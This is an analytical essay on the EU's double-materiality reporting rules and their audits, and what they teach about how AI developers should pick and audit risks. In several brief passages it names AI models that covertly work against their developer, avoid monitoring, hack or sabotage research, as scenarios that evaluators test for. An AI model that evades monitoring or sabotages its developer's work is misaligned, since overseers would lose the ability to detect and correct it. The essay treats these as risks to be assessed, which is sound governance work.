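Nahrstedt could follow 202 of the companies into the second year. In total, they found about 15 fewer topics material, or one fewer for every 13 companies. The share of companies that found pollution material fell the most, by 4.5 percentage points, because ten companies dropped the topic and one added it. The share for affected communities rose by half a point, a net gain of one company, because ten added the topic and nine dropped it.

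Most of the decline came from companies dropping financial risks and opportunities, which they did under almost every topic. The share of companies reporting material harms, averaged over all ten topics, barely changed. Nahrstedt suggests that a harm is hard to dispute once a company has traced it to its own activities, whereas a financial risk leaves more room for judgement. A topic needs to pass only one of the two tests to be included, so most topics stayed in the reports because of their harms, even where companies no longer reported them as financially material.

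Nahrstedt offers three explanations for the overall decline. Companies may have learned to do the assessment better and removed topics that never belonged. They may have moved towards what others in their sector reported. Or they may have narrowed their reports because they expected the EU to relax the rules. All three would produce the same figures, and they could all be true at once. The difference matters to anyone thinking of borrowing the method, because only the first explanation means that it was working.

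There may not be much of a decline to explain, though. EFRAG compared the two years for 554 companies and found an increase, from 6.3 material topics per company to 6.6. The table gives the change in the share of companies that found each topic material, in percentage points:

| Topic | Nahrstedt, 202 companies | EFRAG, 554 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution | −4.5 | +5 |
| Water | −2.0 | +5 |
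| Biodiversity | −1.0 | +4 |
| Resource use | −1.5 | +4 |
| Workers in the value chain | 0 | +4 |
| Affected communities | +0.5 | +4 |
| Consumers and end-users | −0.5 | +2 |

Differences between the samples probably explain some of this. Nahrstedt left out Sweden, which had postponed the law by a year, but Sweden supplied more of EFRAG's second-year reports than any other country. EFRAG also significantly improved the AI system it uses to read the reports between the two years, so the system may have become better at spotting material topics. Nahrstedt's hand count seems more reliable for the direction of change, but it depends on a few companies per topic. Although 82% of the companies in EFRAG's study said they had updated their assessment, most lists of material topics seem to have changed little.

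### Cut-offs that readers cannot see

An outsider who doesn't know a company's cut-off can't tell whether it omitted a topic after careful assessment or for convenience. *Materiality matters (!)* (2025), by the EU's securities markets regulator, ESMA, collects national authorities' reviews of first-year reports from 91 companies in 23 countries. Seventeen of the companies said nothing about their cut-offs. Of the 81 companies whose explanations the authorities could check, 61.7% explained their assessment well enough to meet the purpose of the rule.

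Some of the companies that described their cut-offs had merely copied the scoring steps from EFRAG's guidance. A reader might learn that a company treated everything scoring above 2 out of 5 as material, but not what a score of 2 meant. ESMA praises a better example, in which "low" meant that an environmental problem occurred at one location, "medium" at a few, and "very high" at all of them. Some companies also didn't make clear whether they had scored harms before or after taking their safeguards into account.

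Companies gave weaker explanations for the topics they left out, which is where outsiders most need them. For certain topics, the rules require extra detail on how the company reached its conclusion. The authorities judged this detail sufficient at 59% of companies for topics found to be material, and at 54% for topics left out.

ESMA did not choose a representative sample, and about a third of the companies were applying the ESRS voluntarily. But Nahrstedt cites three smaller studies that also found gaps between how companies described their assessments and what the new rules require. One study covered Spanish and Portuguese companies, one Romanian companies and one Polish companies.

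AI developers would have at least as much reason not to publish their cut-offs. A published cut-off would help a plaintiff show that a developer knew about a risk and scored it just below the cut-off. Still, OpenAI already publishes a figure for what it counts as severe, which is more than those 17 companies did.

### Copying other companies

In the summer of 2025 EFRAG tested its draft rule on safeguards with 28 companies, which worked out how their first assessments would have changed under it. Several said the results would be the same. EFRAG attributes this partly to their use of consultation and of benchmarks from others in their sector, which were "determinant factors" in the assessment. If a company's list stays the same when the rule changes, the rule may not be what determines the list. (The answers may also have been obvious under either rule.)

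Report length is a weak indicator of how many topics a company found material. Spanish companies' first reports averaged 233 pages and Dutch ones 91, but EFRAG found that the number of material topics accounted for only about 4% of the variation in length. EFRAG suggests that national habits and comparison with similar companies explain some of the rest.

Companies that copy each other may add topics as well as drop them. Three of Nahrstedt's companies added business conduct in the second year and none dropped it, probably because almost everyone else already reported on it. Nahrstedt recommends that companies use sector averages to check their own results and defend them against critics. This is sensible advice for a company accused of leaving out an unusual topic, but it also gives companies a reason to stay close to the average.

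The pressure would be stronger in AI, where there are few developers and their lists already overlap. Suppose each of five developers has a 30% chance of noticing some neglected danger. If they search independently, the chance that at least one notices it is

*1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%*

If four of them copy the fifth, it is 30%. A developer could still learn from its competitors if it used their lists only to add risks to its own.

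### Harm to people outside the company

The impact test is meant to catch harms to outsiders even when they don't affect the company's finances. In the first year, however, fewer than 5% of companies in EFRAG's sample found communities' civil and political rights material, and the share was no higher for indigenous peoples' rights. Many of these companies may have no effect on political rights, but the pattern is worryingly similar to that in American securities filings, where companies almost never disclosed damage to public information or democratic processes.

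One possible reason for the gap between utilities and information technology companies is that a power station's neighbours can see it and complain to the council, while the people a software product harms may live anywhere and may never learn which company was responsible. An AI developer is much more like the software company in this respect.

Eight of the 23 information technology companies in Nahrstedt's sample did not find consumers and end-users material, perhaps because they sell mainly to other businesses. A developer that sells access to its model could reason the same way and overlook the patients, job applicants and tenants affected by its customers' products.

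Companies can also keep a topic on the list but stop reporting a harm under it. Among industrial companies, the share that reported a material harm to communities fell by 10.6 percentage points in the second year, but the share that found the topic material did not fall with it. Similarly, a developer could keep "manipulation" on its assessment list but test only for the mildest forms.

### Effort spent on paperwork

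Companies complained most about the work the assessment involved. According to EFRAG, they said it put too much emphasis on process and too little on the outcome. Some treated the standard list of topics as a checklist and documented why each item was immaterial. Companies often scored individual impacts before considering what was already obvious from their strategy. Some also used a separate EFRAG list of data items as a checklist, which added unrequested detail to their reports.

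The first-year reports were long and hard to read. They averaged 115 pages, and the longest had about 440. Nahrstedt applied a standard readability formula to the reports available in English and found that a reader would need about 21 years of formal education to follow them. By February 2025, companies and others had sent EFRAG 887 questions about the rules, and EFRAG estimated that it would need two years to deal with all the open issues.

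Developers don't yet have auditors who demand this kind of documentation, so they are under less pressure. But they have less time, because their models change so often.

Recording a short answer for each of the 24 MIT risk types, as suggested earlier, is a modest amount of work, though the complaint about checklists applies to it too. Without these answers, an outsider can't tell whether the developer rejected a risk or never thought of it. The companies ran into trouble because they recorded answers for every small item. A developer could write one paragraph per risk type and go into detail only where somebody disagrees with the answer.

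### Harms with many contributors

Financial companies had the most unusual results in Nahrstedt's study. Only 28% of them found resource use material, compared with 79.7% of the whole sample, and the shares that found pollution and water material were also far below average. A bank uses few raw materials but lends to companies that use many. Nahrstedt suggests that responsibility becomes diluted when an investor owns small parts of many businesses, because it is hard to say which investor is responsible for which environmental damage. The ESRS also lacked guidance for the financial sector.

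AI developers would face this problem with many harms that affect a whole society. Suppose a local newspaper fails if it loses 30% of its readers, and five AI assistants each take 8%. The newspaper loses 40% and closes. Each developer can truthfully say that the newspaper would have closed anyway, because the other four assistants took 32%. If each developer scored only the difference its own product made, all five would score the harm at zero.

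A developer can avoid this by scoring the combined harm whenever its product contributes to it, and considering its own share only when deciding what to do. This requires estimating the effects of competitors' products, which the developer may not know. But a rough estimate of the combined harm is better than five scores of zero, even if each accurately reflects one developer's share.

### Whether the method changed anything else

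So far the evidence concerns what companies wrote. In *Reporting for change*, Panfilo, Scarpa and Canestraro (2025) studied 442 companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large European shares, for the financial year 2022. They found no significant difference in how companies managed environmental, social and governance risks between those that used double materiality and those that didn't, and the result held up in additional checks.

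The companies were not yet subject to the CSRD, so those that used double materiality mostly did so voluntarily and without the detailed ESRS procedure. Volunteers tend to be keener, which should, if anything, have made a difference easier to find. *Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Risk Dimension in Corporate Sustainability Reporting* mentions several possible reasons for the result: the reporting may have been symbolic, the companies may already have managed these risks well, or it may have been too early to see any effect.

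EFRAG's second-year study found that the average company set measurable targets for only 3.3 of its 6.4 material topics. Nearly all companies had a climate target, and 82% had one for their own workforce, so most of the missing targets were for other topics. EFRAG interprets this as a gap between what companies call material and what they commit to, although a company can manage a topic without setting a target.

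Putting a risk on the assessment list would commit an AI developer to some work, so the method would almost certainly have some effect. But the work could become a formality if the developer runs a weak test, records that it found nothing and releases the model as planned. To guard against this, the developer should say in advance which result would make it delay the release or strengthen its safeguards.

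### Were these teething troubles?

Companies and their advisers can reasonably reply that nobody does this well the first time. ESMA called the results encouraging for a first year, and there were signs of improvement in the second. In the first year, 19 of Nahrstedt's 241 companies wrote so vaguely that readers could not tell which kinds of finding lay behind their material topics. In the second year, only 7 of 202 did. Reports from the companies that EFRAG followed also shortened slightly, from an average of 108 pages to 103.

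This defence works for faults caused by confusion, because companies will gradually learn how much detail to include and how to explain a score. It works less well for faults caused by incentives, because a company that benefits from hiding its cut-off will still benefit in its tenth year of reporting. Copying also becomes easier over time, since there were hardly any finished ESRS reports to copy in the first year and hundreds by the second.

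AI developers can't safely rely on later reports to fix mistakes in the first, as a company can when it wrongly leaves out water. If a developer wrongly leaves a catastrophic risk off its first list and releases the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the weights when it corrects the list the following year.

### What the 2026 revision did about it

The Commission wanted to reduce the administrative burden on companies and make them more competitive. It also asked for clearer instructions on materiality, partly because it feared auditors were encouraging companies to report too much and spend too much on the assessment. EFRAG received 823 responses to its first call for evidence in 2025 and 717 to the draft that followed. Companies mostly wanted more cuts, while civil society groups thought the draft had already cut as much as it could without a serious loss of information.

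The revision dealt most thoroughly with the paperwork. In addition to allowing a top-down route and cutting mandatory items, it no longer requires companies to repeat the whole assessment every year if nothing significant has changed. EFRAG's version also no longer requires them to consider every item on the standard list of topics. Even so, *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026), an analysis by the Luxembourg law firm Arendt, warns companies not to assume that having less to report will make the assessment less work.

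The revision did much less about the other faults:

- **Cut-offs.** Arendt points out that there are still no standard numerical cut-offs and no assessment templates for particular sectors. Some of EFRAG's advisers wanted it to specify what evidence a company needs for a top-down conclusion, but EFRAG decided that this would undermine the simplification.
- **Copying.** EFRAG suggests "peers' practices" as one source of inspiration when a company decides which well-managed harms its readers still need to know about.
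- **Many contributors.** Fund managers no longer have to assess harms connected with investments that they manage for clients, provided they have a legal duty to those clients and don't share in the gains or losses. As Arendt says, this leaves a gap in the information.

EFRAG's technical expert group proposed that companies consider how sub-topics affect one another. The board rejected this because it thought the requirement would make the test too rigid, and it noted that other parts of the standards already describe the links. The proposal would have been useful for AI, because the links can be the main danger for a developer. A model that can hack might be manageable, and so might one that tries to avoid monitoring, but a model that does both could lead to loss of control.

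The new reliefs worried supervisors. ESMA (2025) accepted that some were understandable after the first year's difficulties but warned that the reliefs should not undermine the purpose of the standards. Of the 22 members of EFRAG's own board, 17 approved the general standard, nine of them with reservations, and five voted against it.

### Relying on a rule that can be withdrawn

The EU adopted the original standards in July 2023. On 26 February 2025, while companies were still publishing their first reports, it proposed to cut the standards back, so the decision came before anyone could study how the method had worked. According to Nahrstedt, the changes exempt about 80% of the companies that the law would have covered.

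The case for scaling back the reporting rules was weaker than its supporters suggested. Consultants hired by EFRAG to estimate the costs and benefits of its draft predicted that companies would save 44% of their reporting costs, a figure some board members doubted. The consultants did not expect the draft to significantly affect companies' competitiveness, although improving it was one of the main reasons for the simplification. Their analysis covered only the simplified standards, not the much larger cut in the number of companies required to report.

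The definition of double materiality survived these changes, but it is of little use to the public if the law no longer makes most companies apply it. Some companies may apply it anyway. By the second year, only six of the 208 companies that Nahrstedt could still assess had stopped following the ESRS. But that was before the narrower law took effect, and these were large companies that had already paid to set up their reporting.

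An AI developer that used the method only because a law required it might therefore stop within a few years, and might start removing risks from its list as soon as it expected the law to change. AI rules are at least as vulnerable to such changes, since governments also worry about losing an AI race.

A developer's own policy is no harder to weaken. The EU adopted the revised standards about 16 months after its proposal, having asked for public comments three times and published the objections of those who voted against the draft. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks simply by publishing a new version of its framework. A developer that adopted double materiality voluntarily could make it harder to drop risks from its assessment list by promising to announce and explain any removal some months before it took effect.

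## Whether an outsider can check the result

If a developer announces every change to its assessment list, outsiders can see which risks are on the list but not whether the list is good. An auditor could ask whether the developer followed its stated procedure, whether the evidence supports the scores, and whether the list is right.

The list can be wrong even if the developer followed its procedure and had good evidence for every score. In the earlier worked example, an auditor could confirm that the biological attack's combined score of 5 is below the cut-off of 8, and that competent experts put its yearly chance at 0.1%. The developer would get a clean audit report, and nobody would assess the attack. To prevent this, the auditor would have to object to the scoring rule, but auditors usually take the rule as given.

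### What auditors of sustainability reports do

The CSRD requires an independent auditor to give an opinion on a company's sustainability report, including the materiality assessment the company used to decide what to report. But the law requires only limited assurance, which means the auditor does enough work to say that nothing suggested the report was materially wrong. Under reasonable assurance, the level that applies to annual accounts, the auditor states that the report is right in all material respects. The original CSRD envisaged a later move to reasonable assurance, but the Omnibus changes dropped it.

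According to the audit website Ciferi, an auditor giving limited assurance mostly questions staff and checks whether the figures look consistent. For reasonable assurance, the auditor also inspects source data, redoes calculations and looks for outside evidence. These extra checks could matter a great deal for the biological attack. When asked about the method, staff might say that the developer had consulted three experts and used a central estimate. By redoing the calculation, the auditor might find, as in the earlier example, that the average of the three estimates gives more than three times as many expected deaths as the middle one.

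Auditors will soon have a common international standard for this work, ISSA 5000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It covers both levels of assurance and applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to the law firm Linklaters. The EU has planned its own standard for limited assurance, which could add to ISSA 5000 or omit parts of it (Accountancy Europe, 2024).

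Auditors can use ISSA 5000 with any "suitable criteria". IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025) treats the ESRS as suitable because a recognised organisation develops them through a transparent process. A developer's own rule for choosing AI risks has no such backing, so an auditor would first have to decide whether the rule is clear enough to audit against. "Assess if severity = 5, or if severity × likelihood ≥ 8" is probably clear enough if the developer defines each score, but "Assess the risks we consider most serious" isn't, because any list of risks would satisfy it.

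Auditors also use "materiality" to mean how large an error in a report must be before it matters to them. *Demystifying Materiality in Accordance with ISSA 5000*, a guide from the accountancy body ACCA, distinguishes this from the company's own materiality assessment. XRB, which sets reporting standards in New Zealand, had also wanted ISSA 5000 to separate the two. An auditor might ignore a 2% error in a data centre's electricity use. For an assessment list, the natural equivalent is an error that doesn't change what is on the list, such as scoring an obvious catastrophe at 24 instead of 25.

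An auditor who is not satisfied with a report can issue a qualified conclusion (the report is acceptable apart from a stated problem), an adverse conclusion (the report as a whole is wrong) or a disclaimer (the auditor could not get enough evidence to conclude anything). IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes model wording for each. A qualified conclusion that named one missing risk would be very useful to readers of an AI developer's list of risks.

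The Commission's worry about over-reporting suggests that auditors have, if anything, made materiality assessments longer. One more short review would take an AI developer only a few days, but an auditor who wanted paperwork for every small item would pull specialists away from testing.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU already has outsiders audit how technology companies assess risks to society. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), very large online platforms and search engines must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to public health, civic debate and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission, they must do this at least once a year and before they launch any function likely to affect those risks. Independent auditors check their compliance every year.

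*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 audit reports from the first round, 17 of which came from EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The auditors mostly checked procedure. They looked at whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks, linked the risks it found to safeguards, and produced paperwork that broadly matched the law. Most of their conclusions on the risk duties were positive, sometimes with rather vague requests for clearer policies or better documentation.

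According to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), platforms had defined some of the compliance benchmarks themselves. The auditors had little else to use, because there was no agreed standard for assessing systemic risks well. An auditor who uses the client's benchmark can confirm that the client met it, but a platform that looked for too few risks could still pass.

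The auditors were just as cautious about the duty to assess new functions. The law requires an extra assessment before a platform launches anything likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks, but it doesn't define that phrase. Albert found that at least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out this assessment. They did not say that a particular launch should have been assessed, because that would have required them to decide for themselves what counts as critical.

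Only one auditor reached negative conclusions on how a platform managed its risks. FTI Consulting found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks, although the law explicitly requires this. X said it had assessed the data-related risks separately but couldn't produce the document. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI objected that X treated this policy purely as a safeguard, when it could also create risks. An AI developer could make a similar mistake with a monitoring system, which may catch attackers but also collects private conversations.

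X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties the Commission was investigating.

BDO was following guidance from an industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Under that guidance, auditors should often withhold a conclusion where the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers on their risk duties for this reason. Albert suspects that the auditors were also worried about liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. So outsiders learn least from the audit where a regulator already suspects a problem. If auditors of AI developers in the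 United States did the same, they could withhold conclusions about safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI because of the Federal Trade Commission's current inquiry.

KPMG (2026), which carries out some of these audits, compared audit opinions on all the duties in the DSA across the two years. Positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, positive opinions with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Platforms may well be complying better, but X's change of auditor shows that negative opinions can also disappear without any improvement, and readers can't tell from these percentages which has happened.

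### Evaluators inside AI developers

AI developers have recently begun to let outsiders examine far more than paperwork. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, had begun work inside the company with "employee-like access". Six METR employees work at Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto what METR publishes.

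This is a large improvement on METR's earlier terms. When METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), it had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic allowed publication and made no redactions.

Unlike most DSA auditors, METR was willing to question the evidence, even under the weaker terms. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about models that automate research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

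The fuller access has limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence supports.

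None of these reviews covers the choice of risks. In each review of a Risk Report, METR took a section on a risk that Anthropic had already chosen and examined how well Anthropic had assessed it. General descriptions of an evaluator's job are broader. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), about a separate arrangement with the consulting firm, says evaluators can verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments and "identify blind spots". A missing risk is surely a blind spot, but evaluators aren't obliged to look for one. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily by asking METR to review its criteria for choosing catastrophic risks, which it has promised to include in every Risk Report, and the risks those criteria exclude.

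OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a different job. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the jobs, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two.

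| Assessor | What it examines | Can it question OpenAI's choice of risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anybody would notice | No, it has four set questions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | No |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well monitoring works | Only within that run, where it sets its own priorities |
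| Transluce | What OpenAI's alignment tests cover and how good they are | Partly, for alignment |

Transluce comes closest to checking a developer's list of risks. It could find that OpenAI has no test for some kind of bad behaviour, which was the gap in the sycophancy case. But it reviews tests of how models behave, so it would not be expected to ask whether OpenAI should also assess job loss or nuclear weapons.

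Transluce has only six weeks and a handful of models. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce plans to publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the board committee that oversees safety will get the full version. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule makes dissent harder to report, since what a researcher says privately may be the only evidence that they worry about an untested risk.

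Whether outsiders can trust an evaluation also depends on who pays the evaluator and who can dismiss it. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's staff are socially too close to AI company employees to pass the independence test that accountants face, and that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. METR disclosed the social ties itself. Its criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it is willing to disagree with the company, but X replaced an auditor that was also willing to disagree. A developer that wanted outsiders to trust its auditor could let an outside body choose the auditor, or at least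 promise to publish its reasons for ending an appointment early.

### Would two teams produce the same list?

Suppose a developer gives two teams the same candidate risks, evidence and cut-off, has them work separately, and compares their lists. If the lists differ a lot, the result depends on who did the work. An auditor who approved one list would have had to approve the other too, since both teams followed the procedure.

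An outsider can probably check the easier parts of the work. Allmendinger and colleagues found that a human coder and a language model agreed closely when sorting AI incidents by type. Judging how likely and how severe a future harm would be is much harder, and specialists can disagree even when they have seen the same evidence. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

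In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This shows that two competent teams can agree about the level of risk and still disagree about whether models have crossed a written threshold. However, it is a single case, and it concerned a risk that was already on the list.

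Disagreement should be most common near the cut-off. If a team using the method would list a certain risk with probability *p*, then two independent teams will disagree about it with probability

*2p(1 − p)*

Suppose two teams apply the method independently. If each has a 99% chance of listing an obvious risk, they will disagree about it roughly 2% of the time. If each has a 50% chance of listing a borderline risk, they will disagree 50% of the time. A developer therefore can't judge its method by trying it only on biological weapons and cyber attacks, because almost any method would list those.

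A simple percentage can also make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two teams each choose ten of the 24 MIT risk types, and eight of their choices are the same. They agree about 20 of the 24 types (the eight that both listed and the twelve that both left out), or 83%. But if they had chosen at random, they would have agreed about 51% of the types anyway. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

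*κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.833 − 0.514) ÷ (1 − 0.514) ≈ 0.66*

Even the corrected figure doesn't show which four types the teams disagreed about. All four might be minor, or one might be the biological attack. The developer should therefore name the disputed risks and briefly review each one. If each team wrongly leaves out a serious risk 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will leave it out only 4% of the time.

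Two teams from the same company probably won't make independent mistakes, because they will have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues. At least one team should come from outside, and it should score the risks before it sees the developer's scores. Each team should also draw up its own list of candidate risks before seeing the other's. If they start from a shared list, they can agree on every score and still miss a risk that wasn't on it.

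A repeatable method can also be a bad one. If a developer assessed only the four mandatory risks in the EU Code of Practice, every team would produce the same list, and it would leave out sycophancy. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which refers to thousands of deaths, is probably more repeatable than a judgement about scale, scope and irremediable character, but it excludes more. A developer can make the ESRS test more repeatable without narrowing it by describing each level in terms that someone else could check. For example, level 2 for scope could mean that more than 1,000 people are affected, and level 3 more than 100,000.

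### The record an auditor would need

An auditor can't reconstruct a decision from the final list alone. The developer would have to keep the following, ideally from the start of the process:

| What the developer records | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Every candidate risk, who proposed it and when | Whether the developer ignored any proposal |
| The source of each estimate | Whether the source supports the figure |
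| Scores, with ranges and with and without safeguards | Whether the arithmetic is right, and how much depends on the safeguards |
| The cut-off and the date it was set | Whether the developer chose it after seeing the scores |
| The reason for each exclusion | Whether the reason is sound, and whether similar risks got similar treatment |
| Objections from staff and advisers | Whether anybody answered them |
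| Events that trigger a new review | Whether the developer missed one |

A developer has to attach each source to a particular claim. Under the DSA, an EU board publishes an overview of the main systemic risks every year. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview because readers can't match specific sources to specific claims. If a developer listed 200 papers at the end of its risk report, an auditor who wanted to know where the 0.1% came from would have to read all of them.

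The easiest way for a developer to prove that it set the cut-off before scoring any risks is to give the auditor the cut-off before scoring starts. To also prove the date to the public without revealing the cut-off yet, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the document that states it. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and any later change to the file would produce a different string. The developer would have to commit to a single document, because otherwise it could publish hashes of several and later reveal only the most convenient one.

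The auditor should read every exclusion, because a small sample would probably miss an important mistake. Suppose a developer assesses ten of the 24 risk types and wrongly leaves out one of the other 14. An auditor who checks four of the 14 at random has a 29% chance (4 ÷ 14) of picking that one. If the developer has written a paragraph on each, reading all 14 would take an afternoon, and the auditor could spend the rest of the time on the most severe risks.

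Objections are the easiest part of the record to lose. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the sycophantic update felt slightly off. If their objections had been put in writing, somebody would have had to answer them before the launch. EFRAG already does something similar by publishing its board members' votes and reservations. Staff at an AI developer may need to object anonymously, since they risk more than board members do.

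Some of the record will have to stay secret. METR's table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss is a good model for this. An auditor could see the full record, and the public version could show where material was removed and whether the conclusion depends on it.

### How often to look again

Paragraph 34 of EFRAG's general standard, which covers the review at each reporting date, lists changes that can require an update, including changes in a company's activities, business relationships, methods and understanding of its impacts. These are sensible reasons for an AI developer to update too. For example, a new paper showing that models can evade a common type of monitoring would change the developer's understanding of its impacts, even if its products stayed the same.

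Tying the review to a yearly reporting date is a problem because developers release and update models throughout the year. A yearly review could have come just before at most one of OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o. If a developer releases models at random times during the year and reviews its list every 31 December, models will have been in use for six months on average before the next review.

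Outside checks can also be slow. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, the date its conclusions apply to. Its earlier pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a fixed four-week window. A shared window makes it easier to compare companies, but a model finished a week after the window closes has to wait for the next round. The 2025 audit report on X warns that its findings may not hold in future because digital services can change quickly, and AI models change at least as fast.

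The DSA's rule of reviewing before any important launch suits AI better than a yearly date, but "critical impact" was too vague for auditors to enforce. A developer should choose triggers that leave little room for argument. For example, it could review its list whenever:

- a new model passes a set score on a test of hacking or biology;
- a model gains a new kind of access, such as the ability to spend money or run code without supervision;
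- a product opens to a new group of users, such as children;
- somebody gets past a safeguard that the developer had relied on;
- an incident or a published study reveals a type of harm that nobody had proposed as a candidate risk.

A trigger should apply before the company's own staff start using the model, because a model can evade monitoring or sabotage research without going on sale. Most of these reviews could be short. The team would check whether the change undermines the reason for excluding any of the risks it left out.

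An outside auditor can't repeat a full audit every few weeks, but a yearly audit could cover the method and the record, including whether the developer missed any triggers. Between audits, the evaluators who already work inside the company could read the updated list before a major release. They should always see it before the developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can withdraw the weights if the next audit finds a problem.
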